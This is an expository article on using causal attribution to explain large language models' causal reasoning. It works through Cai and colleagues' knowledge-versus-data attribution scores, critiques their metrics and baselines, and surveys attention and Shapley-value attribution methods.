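# Causal attribution for explaining large language models and for improving their causal reasoning by fine-tuning

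## What causal attribution is and what causal reasoning is

Causal attribution is a method for explaining a large language model's output. An investigator changes one part of the model's input or network, leaves everything else as it was, and measures how the output changes. Causal reasoning is a model's ability to answer questions about what causes what, what an action would change, or what would have happened otherwise. Some research uses attribution to find out how a model answers causal questions, then uses the finding to train the model to answer them better. For example, in *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Liu and Song (2024) measured what several models relied on when looking for causes, then trained a model to correct the weakness they had found.

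### Language models and fine-tuning

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. Inside each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model turns the last token's final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, and repeats the process with the new token added. The model generates answers to causal questions in the same way as any other text.

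What the network computes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it shifts the weights so that the desired answers become more probable. Changing every weight takes a lot of memory. A cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains a small added update. Where the original model multiplies by a weight matrix W, the adapted model multiplies by

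W + (α/r) BA

B and A are two thin matrices, r (the rank) is the dimension they share, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank of 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Cai and colleagues used a rank of 8 and an α of 32 on Mistral-7B, an openly available model with about seven billion weights, and the run took 33 minutes. This small update applies to every prompt the model receives afterwards, including those unrelated to causes.

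### Two questions that share a word

Causal attribution identifies what caused a model to give a particular answer. Causal reasoning is the model's own reasoning about what causes what, which we can test by comparing its answers with the facts. We can correctly explain why a model gave an answer even when that answer is wrong about cause and effect.

Cai and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the Galton data on heights within families and asked which variables cause which. The model named the accepted relations, such as the one from a father's height to his child's. The researchers then switched the numbers around so that the data supported the reverse of every relation, but the model's answers stayed the same. They scored the answers with F1, a measure that reaches 1 when a model names all the correct relations and no wrong ones. After the switch, the model still scored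 1.0 against the original relations, but only 0.13 against the reversed ones.

At least for this model and this dataset, the variable names produced the answer, and the numbers made almost no difference. The answer was wrong as an analysis of the data in the prompt. Relying on the names was defensible here, because fathers' heights do influence their children's, and a sensible person might also distrust a table that implied the reverse. But it doesn't help when the names are misleading or when nobody yet knows the answer, which is when people most need causal discovery, the task of working out which variables cause which from data, background knowledge or both.

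### Seeing and doing

Researchers use structural causal models to define exactly what counts as a correct answer to a causal question. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines a structural causal model by four parts: the variables of interest, background variables that stand for everything outside the model, a function for each variable of interest that computes its value from its direct causes and the background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The model can be drawn as a causal graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

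Their main example concerns an invented drug. It reduces to three variables: R, whether a patient has natural resistance to a disease; X, whether the patient takes the drug; and Y, whether the patient survives. The rules are these:

- R = 1 for 25% of patients.
- X = 1 for 86% of resistant patients and 10% of the others.
- With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients survive and 30% of the others.

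The original has a fourth variable, a symptom that only resistant patients show and that prompts physicians to prescribe the drug. Including its effect in the rule for X changes none of the probabilities below. The graph has arrows from R to X, from R to Y and from X to Y. Because R influences both the treatment and the outcome, it is a confounder.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 2,500 are resistant. Of these, 2,150 take the drug, and all survive. Another 750 patients, who are not resistant, also take it, and all die. The survival rate is therefore 74% among patients who take the drug and 32% (2,270 of 7,100) among those who don't, which makes the drug look excellent.

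Now suppose a health official gives the drug to everyone. This is an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and leaves the other rules unchanged. It is written do(X = 1). The do-operator replaces the rule for X with the constant 1, so resistance no longer affects who gets the drug. The 2,500 resistant patients survive and the other 7,500 die, a survival rate of 25%. Under do(X = 0), where nobody gets the drug, 1,750 resistant patients and 2,250 others survive, a rate of 40%.

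| Survival rate | Drug | No drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed: Y given X | 0.74 | 0.32 | +0.42 |
| Under intervention: Y given do(X) | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The drug harms the population on average, although those who take it survive far more often. Two formulas show where the difference comes from:

P(Y | X) = Σᵣ P(Y | X, R = r) P(R = r | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σᵣ P(Y | X, R = r) P(R = r)

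They differ only in the last term. Observation gives resistant patients a weight of 74%, their share among those who took the drug, while intervention gives them a weight of 25%, their share in the whole population. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the second formula for a graph of this shape and warns that data cannot contradict the graph, because every pair of variables has an arrow between them. The result therefore depends on the assumption that R is the only common cause, and anyone who has not measured R cannot use the formula.

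Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels:

- **Association:** What does a symptom tell me about a disease?
- **Intervention:** If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?
- **Counterfactual:** Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

A counterfactual question takes what actually happened as given and asks what would have happened to the same individuals if something had been different. In the drug example, Bareinboim and colleagues calculate that only about 2% of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it. Of those who went without it and survived, about 89% would have died had they taken it. No experiment can check either figure directly, because nobody can go back and treat the same patient differently. Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that information from one level almost never determines the answers at the levels above it, however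 much of it one collects.

In 2018 Pearl concluded from this hierarchy that the learning machines of the day were limited to association. Language models are harder to place because their training text includes statements about causes and reports of experiments, which a model can repeat without deriving them. In their survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) report that advanced models do very well on short counterfactual questions with a single changed premise, and on choosing the likelier cause in a few sentences of text. Their accuracy drops sharply when the text is long and an event has several causes of different strength. GPT-series models also tend to report causes where there are none. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this comes from a bias in the language itself, because writers mark causal links with phrases like "lead to" but seldom mention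 that two events are unrelated.

### What different attribution methods measure

A language model is much easier to intervene on than a population of patients. To find the effect of one sentence in a prompt, an investigator can remove it and run the model again, without needing a formula to correct for confounders. If random token sampling is turned off, the investigator can also rerun the same case with only one thing changed, which medical researchers can never do with a patient.

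Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, build this idea into their definition of influence. A piece of the input influences a generated text if removing the piece makes that text substantially less probable. They measure the effect as a drop in log-probability:

log P(text | full input) − log P(text | input without the piece)

Cai and colleagues compare accuracy instead of probability, using versions of a prompt with and without meaningful variable names or numbers. Activation patching applies the same logic inside the network by replacing a component's activation in one run with its activation from another.

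One difficulty with interventions is deciding what counts as removing something. To remove the information in variable names, Cai and colleagues replaced them with invented words such as "bryoto" and "nienet". They avoided letters in alphabetical order because a model might infer an order from them. Redundancy is another difficulty, because if a prompt states a fact twice, deleting either statement may change nothing, and both will seem unimportant. Removing random combinations of pieces, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do, can reveal this, but each combination requires another run of the model.

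Gradients are popular partly because they take little computation. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input number changes slightly. A saliency map shows the size of these rates across the input, often as a heat map. A related method, integrated gradients, averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. A gradient comes from the model's own equations and correctly gives the effect of a very small intervention, so Cai and colleagues are a little unfair when they describe such tools as largely correlational. But the effect of a very small intervention can be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. Suppose a model's confidence rises with the amount of evidence until it reaches a ceiling. At the ceiling the gradient is zero, yet removing all the evidence would lower the confidence. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared gradient scores with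 the measured effects of removal, the scores did worse than the method they were proposing.

Attention weights are cheaper still, because the model computes them anyway. At each position, an attention head adds up vectors from the tokens so far:

output = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

The attention weight αⱼ is the share of the head's attention that token j receives, and the shares sum to one. The value vector vⱼ is what the token supplies. The weight therefore measures how strongly the head selects a token, but not the length or direction of its value vector. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09 to the head's output, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2.

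*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) measures how much each token contributes to the output. It multiplies the token's attention weight by the length of its value vector relative to the output, and by the cosine of the angle between the two, so a token whose value vector points against the output gets a negative score. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 0.708 of the attention on average but contributes only 0.142 of the output. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt to the much larger Llama 405B, almost 80% of attention goes to the start-of-text marker. Their explanation is that when a head has nothing to add, it can attend to a token with a very short value vector, which leaves the text's representation almost unchanged.

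The first token still matters a good deal, though for a reason unrelated to its meaning. It took an intervention to find this out, when Cunningham and Cirone shrank the token's value vector towards zero and the model's predictions got steadily worse. The vector points away from those of the other tokens and appears to cancel the drift that builds up from many small attention weights.

Since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reported that attention weights often do not correlate with gradient measures, researchers have debated whether attention explains a model's predictions. Both measures are imperfect, so their disagreement does not show which is at fault. The paper's stronger evidence is that very different attention patterns could yield the same prediction. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes two later studies. Serrano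 and Smith set the highest attention weight to zero and often saw no change in the prediction, although tokens with high weights still tended to matter more than tokens with low ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention weights learned by one network improved a simpler network that reused them, so the weights must hold some useful information. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, defend attention more strongly. They reject the formal arguments against it and isolate a part of the attention matrix that, in their experiments, plays a causal role in the output.

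Much of the early work used older kinds of network. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, intervened on attention in small models of the current type. They raised attention to prepositions, articles and punctuation by 16–24% and found no consistent change in behaviour. This is modest evidence, because the increase in one model was from 0.0112 to 0.0139, and they confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens, while the behaviour they tested involved distances of 40 to 90.

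Attention weights can be good evidence of how removing parts of the input affects a model's output, once someone has measured enough of these effects to learn which heads predict them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaging attention over all heads predicted the effects poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. They then removed random parts of the input in 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and used the results to learn a coefficient for each head. Attention weighted by these coefficients predicted the effects of removals in new examples about as well as methods that need many new model runs per example.

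### From attribution to training

Using attribution to improve a model takes four steps. The first is attribution, in which the investigator changes one thing at a time and measures the result. The second is diagnosis, which usually needs more than those measurements. Cai and colleagues found from their scores that models relied on variable names, but they learned how the models mishandled the numbers by reading step-by-step answers. Without meaningful names, a model would compute correlations and report them as causes.

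The investigator then chooses the examples, the training objective or the weights to change to correct the diagnosed fault, and trains the model. Cai and colleagues wrote 1,200 examples based on the output of LiNGAM, a statistical method that finds causal direction in linear data with non-Gaussian noise. Finally, the investigator tests the target skill on cases absent from the training set, along with skills that the training was not meant to change. Testing those other skills can reveal catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on something new, which a score on the target skill alone would miss.

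## Measuring how much an answer depends on knowledge and on data

Cai and colleagues split a prompt that asks for causal relations into context, knowledge and data. The context is the instruction to suggest pairs of variables in which one causes the other. Knowledge is whatever the model can infer from meaningful variable names such as "Father's Height". The data are the numbers, in a table with one column per variable. They keep the context and vary the knowledge and the data.

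### Four accuracies and four scores

Two components, each present or absent, make four versions of the prompt. Let A(K, D) be the model's accuracy with both knowledge and data, A(K) its accuracy with names alone, A(D) with numbers alone, and A(∅) with neither. In do-notation, A(D) is the probability of a correct answer under do(knowledge = ∅, data = d). Each attribution score is a difference between two of these accuracies:

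- **Conditional attribution of knowledge:** CAK = A(K, D) − A(D)
- **Conditional attribution of data:** CAD = A(K, D) − A(K)
- **Marginal attribution of knowledge:** MAK = A(K) − A(∅)
- **Marginal attribution of data:** MAD = A(D) − A(∅)

A conditional score measures what a component adds when the other is present, and a marginal score measures what it adds on its own. All four scores range from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the component made the answers worse.

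The Sachs data, which record protein and lipid levels in human immune cells, make a good example. They have 12 variables and 20 accepted causal relations. GPT-4 Turbo's average accuracies over 15 runs were:

| | With numbers | Without numbers |
|---|---|---|
| With meaningful names | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| With invented names | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Subtracting down the columns gives the knowledge scores, CAK = 0.58 − 0.09 = 0.49 and MAK = 0.57 − 0.05 = 0.52. Subtracting across the rows gives the data scores, CAD = 0.01 and MAD = 0.04, so the answers depended almost entirely on the names.

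Accuracy varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.28 for the two prompts with meaningful names. If the runs were independent, the standard error of CAD is about 0.10, so the numerical data might raise accuracy by 0.15 or lower it by as much. The standard error of CAK is about 0.07, which is small compared with its score of 0.49.

A CAD of zero can also mean that the model had no room to improve. On the Galton family heights, GPT-4 Turbo found every relation from the names alone, so CAD could not have been positive however well the model analysed numbers. The evidence that it ignored the numbers comes from the experiment that reversed them, because the names and the numbers supported different answers only in that experiment.

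### An identity that holds for any four numbers

Cai and colleagues derive a relationship between the four scores:

MAD − MAK = CAD − CAK

They present it as a sign of internal consistency and of the robustness of their attribution model. Writing out both sides shows why it holds:

MAD − MAK = [A(D) − A(∅)] − [A(K) − A(∅)] = A(D) − A(K)

CAD − CAK = [A(K, D) − A(K)] − [A(K, D) − A(D)] = A(D) − A(K)

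One accuracy cancels on each side, leaving the same difference. The two sides would be equal for any four numbers, so their equality cannot be evidence that the scores are robust.

The paper's tables contain an error that the identity cannot detect. For GPT-3.5 on the Galton data, they list an accuracy of 0.15 for the prompt with neither component, but the published MAD of 0.17 and MAK of 0.58 imply an accuracy of 0.38, so at least one figure must be wrong. An accuracy of 0.15 would give a MAD of 0.40 and a MAK of 0.81. MAD minus MAK is −0.41 in both cases, so the identity holds with either accuracy.

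The identity still helps catch subtraction errors. It also means that the fourth score adds no information, because the other three determine it.

### Interaction and the Shapley value

Rearranging the identity gives something more interesting:

CAK − MAK = CAD − MAD = A(K, D) − A(K) − A(D) + A(∅)

This quantity is the interaction between knowledge and data. If it is positive, the two together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. This could happen if a model used the names to decide which relations to test and the numbers to test them. If it is negative, the two overlap, or accuracy is already so high with one that the other can add little. On the Sachs data the interaction is only −0.03, so it makes little difference whether one uses the conditional or the marginal scores.

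When the two differ, the Shapley value offers a way to combine them. It comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. The players join one at a time in some order, each gets credit for what the total gains on their arrival, and the Shapley value averages this credit over every possible order. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, give the general formula for component i among n components:

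φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other components, and v(S) is the value reached with that set. Here v is accuracy and n is 2, so there are only two orders. If knowledge arrives first it adds MAK, and if it arrives second it adds CAK. The same reasoning applies to data, and each order has a weight of one half:

φ(knowledge) = (CAK + MAK) / 2

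φ(data) = (CAD + MAD) / 2

For the Sachs data, these are 0.505 and 0.025, which add up to 0.53, the gain from the empty prompt to the full one. Heskes and colleagues call this property efficiency. The Shapley value is the only rule that has this property and three others: a component that never changes the result gets no credit, two components that always contribute equally get equal credit, and credit combines linearly when value functions do.

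However, averaging hides whether a component's value depends on what it is combined with, which matters to anyone deciding how to train a model. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between the components, so a component with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same credit as one that scores 0.5 both times. Cai and colleagues preserve that difference by reporting the four scores separately.

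### What the accuracies count

The definitions refer to the probability of a correct answer, but a list of causal pairs can be partly correct. To estimate accuracy, Cai and colleagues use a measure that they call the true discovery rate (TDR):

TDR = correct pairs listed / all true pairs

Statisticians usually use that name for precision, the share of the listed pairs that are correct. Dividing the number of correct pairs by the number of true pairs instead gives recall, which does not penalize wrong answers. The 12 Sachs variables form 132 ordered pairs, and a model that listed all of them would have a recall of 1 even though 112 of its answers were wrong.

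The paper also reports three measures that do penalise wrong pairs. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of listed pairs that are wrong, or one minus precision. F1 combines recall with precision:

F1 = 2 × TDR × (1 − FDR) / (TDR + 1 − FDR)

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of true pairs the model missed plus the number of false pairs it listed. The model that listed all 132 pairs would have an FDR of 0.85, an F1 of 0.26 and an SHD of 112. A model that listed nothing would have a much better SHD, 20.

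The choice affects comparisons between models. On the Alcohol data, which relate drinking to blood test results, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo both had a recall of 1, but 40% of the pairs GPT-4 listed were false, while GPT-4 Turbo listed no false pairs.

It affects the attribution scores too. These are GPT-4 Turbo's results on the Sachs data, with F1 calculated from the average TDR and FDR:

| | Names and numbers | Names only | Numbers only | Neither |
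|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (TDR) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| False discovery rate | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Mistakes (SHD) | 20.4 | 17.7 | 22.9 | 18.9 |

When the names are present, adding the numbers raises recall by 0.01 and F1 by 0.04 but adds 2.7 mistakes. None of these differences is large compared with the variation between runs, so the numbers probably contributed little by any measure. The contribution of the names is less certain than it appears from recall alone. When the numbers are present, adding the names raises F1 by 0.45 but prevents only 2.5 mistakes, with a standard error of about 2.6. With the full prompt, GPT-4 Turbo found more than half of the true relations but listed about as many false ones, so it made no fewer mistakes than if it had listed nothing.

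Some of the published accuracies may not be recall. On the Stock data, which have three true pairs, GPT-4's accuracy with the full prompt is 0.30 with a standard deviation of zero. That implies every run scored 0.30, but recall in a single run could only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The figure equals one minus the reported FDR of 0.70, so it looks like precision. Accuracy also equals one minus the FDR for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo on all nine datasets when the prompt has neither component. Recall and precision would be equal if the models always listed as many pairs as there were true ones, but nothing in the prompt told them how many to list. If these entries are precision, MAK and MAD subtract one kind of accuracy from another.

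### An empty prompt that scores 0.73

The weakness of the marginal scores is easiest to see in the Cement data, which relate the composition of concrete to its strength through nine variables and eight causal relations. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.99 with names and numbers, 0.99 with names alone, 0.12 with numbers alone and 0.73 with neither. Taken literally, the last two scores would mean that a model shown only meaningless column names could identify almost three quarters of the causes but lost most of this ability when it was also shown the numbers, which is implausible.

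Guessing cannot plausibly explain the result. Nine variables form 72 ordered pairs, of which eight are true, so a random pair has an 11% chance of being correct. The other four models in the study scored between 0.08 and 0.19 on the same prompt.

The other measures are also inconsistent with the score. GPT-4 Turbo's SHD was 8 in every run, which is what a model gets by listing no pairs. A list with some correct pairs could have the same SHD only if it contained as many false pairs as correct ones, and then its FDR would be 0.5. The reported average FDR is 0.27, which is too low for the same answers to have an SHD of 8 and a recall of 0.73.

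To show how much the results depend on this number, the last column of the next table replaces 0.73 with 0.11, the accuracy expected from random guessing, and keeps the other three accuracies the same.

| | Sachs | Cement, as reported | Cement, with 0.11 for the empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAK | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| MAK | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| CAD | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MAD | 0.04 | −0.61 | 0.01 |
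| Interaction | −0.03 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Shapley value of knowledge | 0.505 | 0.565 | 0.875 |
| Shapley value of data | 0.025 | −0.305 | 0.005 |

The reported Cement scores suggest that numbers do serious harm unless meaningful names accompany them. If the baseline is at chance, both the harm and the interaction disappear. CAK and CAD do not change because neither uses the empty prompt, so they are safer to rely on in this study.

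### What removing a component leaves behind

Cai and colleagues delete the numbers, but they replace the column names with invented words because the model needs something to call each column in its answer. These words may not be neutral. "Bryoto", for example, begins like "bryophyte", the botanical term for mosses and their relatives. A model might also do worse simply because it has trouble keeping track of unfamiliar words, and CAK would count that as a loss of knowledge. Keeping the invented words but adding a glossary with their real meanings would test this. If accuracy recovered, the words themselves did not cause the drop.

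Removing the numbers is simpler, but it is less clear which numbers the prompt contained. The Sachs data have 7,466 rows and 12 columns, or almost 90,000 numbers, which is too many for one GPT-4 Turbo prompt. CAD therefore measures the contribution of the rows that fit in the prompt, and more rows or a summary of them might contribute more.

The wording of the instruction may also favour the full prompt. In early trials, models often gave noncommittal replies when asked to "provide" causal pairs, so the researchers asked them to "suggest" pairs instead. They tuned the wording to get accurate answers, then used it to measure accuracy with both components present. It may work less well for prompts missing a component, which would inflate both CAK and CAD.

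Even with neither component, the prompt still shows how many variables there are, their order, and that the researcher expects some of them to be causes. When Cai and colleagues removed the meaningful names, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly linked the columns from left to right, with the first causing the second and so on. The researchers shuffled the columns between runs to keep this tendency from favouring one answer.

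Even when the columns are shuffled, a model that links each column to the next will find some true causes by chance. In a random ordering of n columns, any given cause has a 1/n chance of coming right before its effect, so the model's average recall would be 1/n without using the data. For the 12 Sachs variables that is 0.083, close to the 0.09 that GPT-4 Turbo scored with numbers alone. For a dataset with four variables it is 0.25. An accuracy of 0.25 with invented names could therefore indicate some real analysis on a 12-variable dataset but none on a four-variable one.

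### Choosing a baseline

Using Shapley values to explain ordinary prediction models raises the same problem. These models usually cannot run with an input missing, so they need a replacement value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists several options, including zeros, averages and random draws. It warns that the choice heavily influences the result and that a neutral value may not exist. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) similarly notes that, for tabular data, switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

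*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) compares the Shapley values of the same functions at the same input under different baselines, and finds large differences when the inputs are strongly correlated. It also cites Google's advice to use a single baseline only when there is an informative reference value. Another option is to average attributions over many baselines, which *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) calls "expected explanations". For the causal prompts, this would mean repeating the experiment with many sets of invented names. The spread of the results would show how much the particular words matter.

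The investigator must also choose whether the replacement values should depend on the inputs that remain. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) distinguishes three options: drawing the replacement values at random, drawing values that usually occur with the remaining inputs, or drawing values that would follow from setting the remaining inputs by intervention.

A worked example in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) shows the difference between the last two. X causes M, and M causes Y. A model predicts M as 0.5X + 0.5Y. It predicts 0.5 on average, and 1 when both inputs are 1. If only X is set to 1, the average prediction is also 1, because Y follows from X. If only Y is known to be 1, the result depends on how it came to be 1. Observing Y = 1 is evidence that X is high too, and the average prediction is 0.889. Setting Y to 1 leaves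 X as it was, and the average prediction is 0.75. Under intervention the Shapley values are:

φ(X) = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.75) = 0.375

φ(Y) = ½(0.75 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.125

Under observation they are about 0.306 and 0.194. Y gets over 50% more credit, although neither the model nor the input has changed.

Researchers disagree about whether to condition on observed values or intervene on inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that conditioning confuses association with causation and recommended intervention for almost all purposes. Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that intervening on one input at a time tests a model on combinations that never occur in practice, which can produce implausibly large attributions when inputs are highly correlated.

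Heskes and colleagues criticise both approaches for ignoring how the inputs affect one another in the real world. They argue that choosing a baseline means choosing what counts as normal. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone on two 13 °C days, one in autumn and one in winter. If the baseline ignores the link between season and temperature, both days get the same explanation, although 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Their causal Shapley values also give the season credit for its effect on temperature.

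Part of this dispute does not apply to the experiments with causal prompts. The researcher writes the prompt, and changing a column's name does not change the numbers beneath it, so there is no causal link between the components to follow. The objection about unrealistic inputs still applies, since few people would give a model a table with headings like "nienet".

Which measure is more useful depends on who is using the model. Someone who can describe their variables in words and wants to know whether adding the data would help needs CAD. A laboratory is more interested in MAD if its columns are labelled with codes the model can't interpret. MAD requires a trustworthy accuracy on the empty prompt, and the Cement result shows that Cai and colleagues did not always have one.

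## What the scores show about how models find causes

Cai and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 2 from Anthropic, and LLaMa2-13B, an open model from Meta. All five date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mostly of historical interest, although some of the questions they raise are still open.

The researchers used nine datasets, each with a causal graph that experts accept. They put each dataset's columns in 15 random orders, which gave 135 cases for each version of the prompt. Because they turned off random token sampling, most of the variation between runs on the same dataset probably comes from column order.

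### Names and numbers

These are the conditional scores averaged over the nine datasets, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

| | Knowledge (CAK) | Data (CAD) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.43 (0.07 to 0.87) | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.20) |
| GPT-4 | 0.34 (0.01 to 0.79) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.08) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 (0.08 to 0.88) | −0.01 (−0.15 to 0.14) |
| LLaMa2-13B | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.51) | −0.06 (−0.48 to 0.18) |
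| Claude 2 | 0.44 (0.20 to 0.85) | 0.03 (−0.16 to 0.22) |

Adding meaningful names to prompts that already contained the numbers raised average accuracy for every model on every dataset. Adding the numbers to prompts that already contained the names raised accuracy in 17 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset, lowered it in 24 and left it unchanged in four. The standard deviations of these data scores range from 0.04 to 0.49, so most of the individual differences mean little.

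A data score near zero could mean that a model fails to use the numbers, or that the numbers contain little useful information. Cai and colleagues also ran three standard causal discovery algorithms (PC, FCI and DirectLiNGAM), which use only the numbers. The next table compares the best F1 of the three with GPT-4 Turbo's F1 with numbers alone and with names alone.

| Dataset | Variables | Accepted relations | Best algorithm | GPT-4 Turbo, numbers only | GPT-4 Turbo, names only |
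|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galton (family heights) | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Sachs (immune cells) | 12 | 20 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| DWD (climate and altitude) | 6 | 6 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| MPG (cars' fuel use) | 5 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| EcoSystem (carbon and light) | 4 | 3 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Alcohol (blood tests) | 6 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Cement (concrete strength) | 9 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
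| Stock (share returns) | 5 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Arrhythmia (heart rhythm) | 4 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

On seven of the nine datasets, no algorithm designed to find causes in data reached an F1 of 0.5, so a language model's low score on those datasets is weak evidence against it. Galton is the clearest test, because two of the algorithms recovered the whole graph. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.25 on it, no better than it would have scored, on average, by linking each column to the next.

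When GPT-4 had only the numbers and invented names, it identified causal pairs more accurately than random picking would on all nine datasets, though only slightly so on a few. On the Sachs dataset, 33% of the pairs it listed were correct, while the first variable in a randomly chosen ordered pair has a 15% chance of causing the second. Beating chance doesn't require any causal inference. Strongly correlated variables are more likely than others to have a direct link, so a model could do it by choosing them and guessing the direction.

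Cai and colleagues ran one significance test of this kind. They compared the numbers-only prompt with the prompt that had neither component, using the Sachs data and 20 iterations, and got a p-value of 0.05. They conclude that models have a limited ability to discover causes from numbers. But the p-value is at the usual threshold for significance, the test used only one dataset, and they don't name the model.

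### Reversing the numbers

Cai and colleagues ran the reversal experiment, described earlier for the Galton data, on all nine datasets. They listed each dataset's variables so that causes came before their effects, then reversed the list and rearranged the numbers to match. A high score against the reversed graph would mean that a model had followed the numbers. These are the F1 scores averaged over the nine datasets:

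| | Original numbers, original graph | Reversed numbers, original graph | Reversed numbers, reversed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Claude 2 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

Reversing the numbers hardly changed how well the answers matched the original graph. The largest drop was for GPT-4 on the Alcohol data, from 0.70 to 0.53. Some of the Cement figures look wrong, because GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.97 against the original graph and 0.64 against the reversed one, although no relation can belong to both.

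The averages may overstate the models' tendency to favor names over good numerical evidence. Where the algorithms could not recover the original graph from the original numbers, the reversed numbers were weak evidence for the reversed graph, and a careful analyst might also have relied on the names. But the numbers for Galton were informative, and GPT-4 Turbo still gave the same answers.

### Two variables and a known answer

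Simulated data avoid this problem because the researcher decides which variable is the cause. Cai and colleagues generated pairs of variables with the linear relationships and non-Gaussian noise that LiNGAM requires. They ran LiNGAM on the data, then gave the data and the variable names to each language model, with and without instructions for carrying out LiNGAM. Each accuracy comes from 20 repetitions, and the table shows the average accuracy across the nine datasets that supplied the names.

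| | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LiNGAM itself | 1.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Claude 2 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Only two of the 90 accuracies used to calculate the language models' averages are above 0.60: 0.70 for GPT-3.5 on Galton and 0.75 for LLaMa2-13B on Stock. Guessing the direction at random would score about 0.50, so GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 did much worse than chance.

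The variable names may explain this. Cai and colleagues give an example in which they compute the father's height from the child's, reversing the real causal direction. A model that relied on the names would get such a case wrong every time. GPT-4 Turbo scored zero on Alcohol and Cement, two datasets whose relations it could identify almost perfectly from the names. However, an appendix describes drawing the pairs from the accepted relations, so it is unclear how often the simulated data contradicted the names.

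The poor results with instructions are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. The prompt allowed only the causal pair as output, so models could not write out a calculation. The instructions were also faulty because they relied on fitting a regression and checking whether the residuals, the part of the outcome that the regression leaves unexplained, correlate with the predictor. In ordinary least-squares regression that correlation is always zero, so a model that followed the instructions perfectly could not have found the causal direction. LiNGAM depends on a stricter condition, that the residuals are statistically independent of the predictor.

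### Correlation and column order

Cai and colleagues concluded that models report correlations as causes after reading the models' answers to prompts that asked them to think step by step. The models typically began by discussing which variables were correlated, then went straight to naming causes. They often skipped conditional independence tests, which check whether two variables are still related once a third is held fixed.

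In one example, "feouni" caused "nienet", but GPT-4 gave the reverse. Cai and colleagues attribute the mistake to column order, because "nienet" came first. This would fit with a reliance on correlation. Correlation is the same in both directions, so a model that relies on it needs some other way to identify the cause, and column order is always available.

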